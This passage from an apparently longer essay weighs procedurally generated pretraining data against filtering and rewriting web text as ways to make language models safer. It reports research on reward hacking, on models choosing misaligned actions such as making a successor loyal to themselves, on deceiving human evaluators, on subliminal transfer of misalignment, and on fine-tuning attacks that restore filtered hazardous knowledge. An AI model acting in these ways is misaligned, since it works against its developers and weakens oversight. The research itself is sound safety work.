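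Progress since 2024 has been limited. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later studies found useful bounds for transformers trained on modular addition and on operations from group theory, and that more detailed explanations gave better bounds. The paper explores whether crosscoders, tools that break a network's internal states into simpler features, could provide the explanations, but leaves constructing a formal proof to future work.

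### Why a proof about averages needs a generator

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists the data distribution D as one of the things this kind of proof requires. The proof bounds an average score, which is the sum, over all inputs x, of D(x) times the score on x, so the average is undefined without D. For the lists of four numbers, D is known because the generator makes every list equally likely, and a simple rule gives the correct answers. For web text, one can still score a prediction against the token that came next, but nobody can write down the probability of each document.

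Researchers usually test a model on a sample instead of proving how it behaves. By a standard statistical inequality, measured accuracy on 10,000 independent examples is within 1.6 percentage points of the true average with 99% confidence. This also works for text, but only if future inputs come from the same source as the sample, and no one can state what the source of web text is.

Sampling is also a strong alternative to proof when the generator is known. Testing a max-of-four network on 10,000 random lists would usually give a better estimate of its accuracy than the 95.3% from the shorter proof. The proof is certain, but only about average accuracy. The network might still be wrong on up to 4.7% of inputs, almost 790,000 lists, and the proof doesn't identify them.

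Some other kinds of proof do not need probabilities. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extracts circuits from vision models, where a circuit is a small part of the network responsible for a behaviour. It proves that each circuit agrees with the full model on every input in a continuous region, but guarantees nothing about inputs outside that region. Someone has to define the region, but does not have to specify how likely each image is.

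A distribution can also be known exactly and still be complicated. A fixed language model gives every possible text a definite probability, so Jerpelea could calculate belief states for model-written text. One could therefore state a theorem about average performance on such text, but proving it would require reasoning about the generator's billions of weights as well as those of the network under study. The shorter proof for lists of four numbers worked because the inputs have so little structure that a few hundred thousand combinations can stand for all 16.8 million. Procedural data offers this simplicity as well as exact probabilities.

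### After further training on text

None of these results guarantees anything about a network that is trained further on natural text. Gross and colleagues' bound applies to one set of weights. The mathematical part of the proof covers any weights in the same architecture, so one could recalculate the bound after further training. But the new bound could be much lower, because it would depend on how much of the original mechanism remained, and it would still apply only to lists of numbers.

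The other predictions assume conditions that continued training may break. Belief states should appear in a network that predicts the generator's output almost perfectly, but Stern and colleagues found that models start to lose this ability as soon as the text phase begins. The formula for strategy choice assumes that the mixture of rules stays the same throughout training. The length theorems assume that the final network still fits the original rule on all short inputs.

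Mixing procedural sequences into the text would continue the network's training on the generator's task, so one could still test for belief states or measure accuracy on those sequences. A formal proof would be much harder, because even the smaller model in Hu and colleagues' bracket experiments has almost 20,000 times as many weights as the max-of-four networks, and many more layers in which unexplained errors could accumulate.

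## Specified data and web text as ways to control a model's behaviour

Proofs about trained networks still cover only very small ones, but procedural data might make a model safer in a simpler way, by leaving some kinds of content out of its training. Web text contains human prejudice, stories about rogue machines and information about how people think, while a program that generates bracket sequences contains none of these unless its author adds them. How much this matters depends on whether the content of pretraining data affects a model's behaviour, and on how much of the effect survives later training.

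### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a general form of this argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything in a system that represents what people want or how they think, such as a network that predicts which plans people will approve of. They worried that human models would make very capable future systems harder to check.

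Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs a city's public transport, and whose designs look good when people test it on invented cities. If the system knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good, because it had no way to aim for designs that only look good to people. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, which can be easier than finding one that works. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is no longer strong evidence of knowledge.

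Programming errors are their other main concern. To deceive or manipulate people, a system has to predict what they will get wrong or overlook. An error in a system with this knowledge could therefore do more damage than the same error in one that only solves puzzles. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant mention procedural generation as one way to avoid these risks. They expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. They give no experiment to support this judgement, which concerns training with no human data at all.

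Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, propose something similar, but their aim is to make models reason more flexibly. They think learning facts and reasoning together from text makes this harder. They would first train a network by trial and error on synthetic tasks with few symbols, where the experimenter controls all the rules, and later adapt it to language. Facts would go into a separate memory that the network consults. If this worked, a developer could inspect or withhold knowledge without retraining the part that reasons.

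Han and colleagues tested part of the idea on a small Go board. A program that learned only by playing beat one that had imitated expert games before practising. It won 66% of the games when the other program could move fairly far from its imitation of the experts, and 92% when that program had to stay closer. Early human data can evidently restrict what a system learns later, at least in a game with clear rules and a clear winner. Han and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and reasoning may be inseparable. For example, someone who predicts that a man will pour very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people usually do.

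### Guaranteed safe AI

A known generator might also help with a more formal approach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

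- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

One ranking of world models orders them by how much safety each kind could provide. At the lowest level there is no world model, and assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data, as they are for a model trained on web text. A program that generates training data makes its assumptions explicit. If a system will only ever operate in the world that the program describes, the program could supply both the training data and the world model. Engineers have already written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or can control the surroundings.

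But guaranteed safe AI doesn't require specified training data. The verifier checks the finished system or its outputs, however the developer trained it, so a network could pass after training on web text or fail after training on brackets. The approach does need a precise description of the world in which the system acts, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect that this world will often include people. To avoid having to predict human behaviour exactly, they suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them the person does.

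The world model also has to be very accurate. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is one in 1,000, and 99% if ε is one in 100,000.

Later papers have been more cautious about such proofs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a proof protects people only if, among other conditions, the verifier is sound and the mathematical definition of safety matches what they mean by it. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) says it is impractical to prove safety in every situation for robots and similar systems, because rare cases are too numerous and complex. It recommends proving limits on the probability of failure instead. This requires knowing how likely different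 situations are, which a generator specifies for its own data but not for real settings such as streets and hospitals.

### Removing knowledge from web text

A developer who needs web text can still leave some of it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. They removed documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with questions about related but harmless facts.

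The filter first searches each document for a list of key terms. The strict version removes every document containing at least two of them, which was 8 to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small trained classifier checks the flagged documents from the last part of training and keeps those it classifies as safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictly filtered model did about as well as chance when it scored each answer without seeing the other options, and its general abilities did not noticeably decline.

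The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. This resistance mainly makes an attack more work rather than preventing it, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting suitable text to be harder than running the extra steps.

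The filtered models still did well on the hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained without toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A possible reason is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Procedural data is the extreme case of filtering because it excludes all facts about the world. By the same reasoning, training on it should work well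 for keeping a model ignorant, but it would not guarantee that the model behaves well.

### Text about how AI behaves

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the material about AI. One model's data left out most discussion of AI. Two others received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and stories.

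Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The extra documents covered the situations in one set of questions, which came from articles and similar sources, but not those in a second set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

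| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good conduct worked much better than removing discussion of AI. This weakens the case for procedural data, whose advantage is that it leaves out unwanted content. Training only on brackets avoids examples of misbehaving AI, but a developer would still have to supply examples of good conduct in difficult situations later.

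Much of the difference lasted through further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 2 million conversations, then trained it on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on article questions, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

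Unexpectedly, after the same further training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to train away. The developers knew exactly what they had added, but they could not predict from this whether it would make the finished model better or worse aligned.

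Measured before chat training, the documents had the largest effect when they came near the end of pretraining. After chat training, spreading them throughout pretraining worked slightly better, with 13.2% misaligned choices compared with 15.2% when they were confined to the last 1%. Procedural pretraining comes at the beginning, and its effects tend to fade during the text phase, so it may not be a good way to shape a model's behaviour.

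The study tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well over a long task, and it trained each model only once. The added documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

Training on other documents has worked better against this problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Models that learned to do this also misbehaved elsewhere. Training them on documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour removed this side effect. The documents changed what the models took reward hacking to imply, and did not have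 to hide the hacking itself.

### Traits that pass through model-written data

The documents in Tice's experiment came from language models, so a person chose their subject but not their wording. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that wording can carry more than its meaning. In the original study by Cloud and others (2025), which Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise, the procedure was as follows:

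1. The experimenters told a "teacher" model that it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued sequences of numbers, such as 654, 823, 571.
3. The experimenters removed unsuitable outputs. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this was 23 to 38% of the number data.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers that were left.

The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the experimenters removed numbers with negative associations.

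Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the original sentences instead insulted dolphins, the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Checking what each sentence means is therefore not enough to find everything a model will learn from the data.

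Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones from fine-tuning, but in only 1% when they named a different assistant. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that when the teacher was given its preference through a prompt, as in the experiments above, the preference transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. There was no meaningful transfer of more complex ideas, such as the superiority of AI to humans. The paper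 proposes a more robust method to overcome both limits.

Pretraining normally updates all the weights, so Nief's results make it less likely that large amounts of model-written pretraining text pass on traits this way. It's unclear whether they apply to Gisler's students, which were trained with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't publish its exact method. Where the effect occurs, it is hard to remove. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that estimating each training example's influence on the model is an unreliable way to identify the examples responsible.

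These experiments show that knowing the source of data doesn't always mean understanding that source. The teacher gives every number sequence a definite probability, but nobody can tell from its weights how a preference for owls affects the numbers. An ordinary random-number program could produce a list that looks the same to a reader, but its few lines of code contain no such preference. The random networks that generate NCA data don't contain one either.

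### Filtering, rewriting and generating

The methods differ in how much of the data a developer decides.

| Method | What the developer decides | What remains unknown about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which text to leave out | What the filter missed, and most of what is in the text it kept |
| Rewriting by a model | Subject and intended meaning | Patterns that the model adds through its choice of words |
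| Generating by a program | Every rule and probability | Little, if the program is short |

Developers can combine several ways of controlling a model's behaviour through its training data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes SafeLM, a project that filters web text, rewrites unsafe documents as safer ones, adds examples of refusals and moral education, and marks harmful passages with a special token. Filters can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful text.

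Rewriting can fail even without hidden signals. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model produce false versions of the hazardous biology documents, hoping that a model trained on them would be harder to misuse. Training on these documents often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions instead. They suspect the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess the answers.

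Generating data gives the most control, but generated data is also the least like the tasks people want a model to do. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this problem. Even if a system that knows nothing about people became excellent at proving theorems, someone would still have to turn human problems into theorems, and the more of that work a machine does, the more it has to know about what people want. Even puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Overseeing a system's reasoning closely may also require it to learn about its overseers.

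The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. TabPFN, the network for analysing tables, was trained entirely on generated tables and makes useful predictions about real ones. Unlike a conversational assistant, it doesn't need knowledge of people, because the user decides what to predict and what to do with the answer.

### From known data to known behaviour

Even complete control over the data does not fully determine a model's behaviour, because training on a generator's output does little to constrain how the network handles inputs the generator never produces. Predictions from readable data are imperfect too. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI reads a fine-tuning data set before any model is trained on it and estimates how likely each kind of misbehaviour is. Its forecasts were well above chance but not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data.

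Procedural data may be more useful for studying such failures. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial world to vary how many examples of a misaligned behaviour a model saw in pretraining. The model then learned the correct behaviour, and finally the misaligned one on a single narrow task. More exposure in pretraining made the misbehaviour spread further if that task was hard, but made little difference if it was easy. For the hard task, the ratio of the spread to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Repeating the experiment on web text would be much harder, because nobody knows how many such examples it already contains.

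A model can also use the skills that procedural data teaches, such as finding and combining information from its input, for harmless or harmful purposes, whether summarising a medical report or following dangerous instructions. O'Brien's filtered models were vulnerable to hazardous information in the prompt, which filtering the training data can't remove. If training on brackets improves retrieval from the input, as Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded, it could make a model better at using that information.

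The most direct objection to applying the safety argument to current language experiments is that the models still learn mostly from text. In Hu and colleagues' smaller experiments, text made up about 95% of the training steps. Lee and colleagues trained on 164 million NCA tokens and then on 4 to 98 billion tokens of text, so text made up 96 to 99.8% of the total. The models are still exposed to any prejudice, hazardous fact or story about AI in that text. Lee and colleagues give human bias as one reason to look for alternatives to text, but they tested their models on prediction and reasoning, not bias.

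Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to model humans very well or not at all, and to decide early. A model trained first on bracket sequences and then on billions of tokens of web text still learns about people, so a short procedural phase brings almost none of the benefits they describe.

It is unclear whether any released general-purpose language model has had a procedural phase. Lee and colleagues name none in their review of earlier work, and the main experiments with brackets and automata used research models with at most 7 billion weights. A procedural first phase remains untested in training runs of trillions of tokens, the scale used by the developers of leading models.

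The safety argument would apply much better to Lee and colleagues' long-term plan of training mostly on synthetic data, with only a small, curated body of text, because people could read all of that text. Assuming three words for every four tokens and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need about 25 working years to read a billion tokens, and a hundred people would need about three months. The 98 billion tokens in Lee's longest run would take a hundred people almost 25 years. It is unknown whether a model could learn language well from only a billion tokens of text, and Lee and colleagues found that adding more NCA data eventually stopped helping for all but the simplest automata.
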